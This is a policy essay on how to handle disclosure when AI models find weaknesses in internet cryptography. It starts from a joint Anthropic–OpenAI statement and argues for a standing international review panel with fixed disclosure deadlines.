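Publication is hard to grade because it is irreversible and the benefits of openness are often large. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to publish about weaknesses that their unreleased models found in internet cryptography. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they say that they made their discoveries separately and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

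Their decision fits Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. Withholding the methods gives organisations time to replace vulnerable systems, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the result or looking for a better defence. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak also cannot easily decide what to replace first.

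Secrecy may not last long either, because the two companies say they found such weaknesses separately. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone else would find and reveal the methods, they would have a 54% chance of staying secret for a year and a 29% chance for two. The true monthly chance is unknown, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years.

Who should make such decisions? The developer knows about the finding first and understands it best, but it has commercial reasons to announce an impressive result and to play down a risk that might lead to restrictions on its models. A government can warn the operators of critical systems and coordinate repairs, but its intelligence agencies may prefer to exploit a weakness quietly. People in every country rely on the same cryptography, and most of their governments had no part in the decision.

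An advisory board has played this role in biology. In 2011 a US board of scientists and security experts asked two journals to leave the methods out of two bird-flu studies. A few months later it reviewed revised versions and recommended publication. The board had no commercial stake, but it became involved only after the researchers had finished the work and submitted their papers. Research agents leave even less time for review, because they can produce hundreds of results in a day.

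A better arrangement would be a standing panel of independent specialists, operators of the affected systems and representatives of several countries. Developers would have to bring it any finding that meets criteria set in advance, and the panel would decide who needs to know the details and how long everyone else should wait. It could follow the practice in software security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the manufacturer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. Cryptography would need a longer period, but a deadline would still require companies and governments to fix the problem or explain publicly why they need more time.
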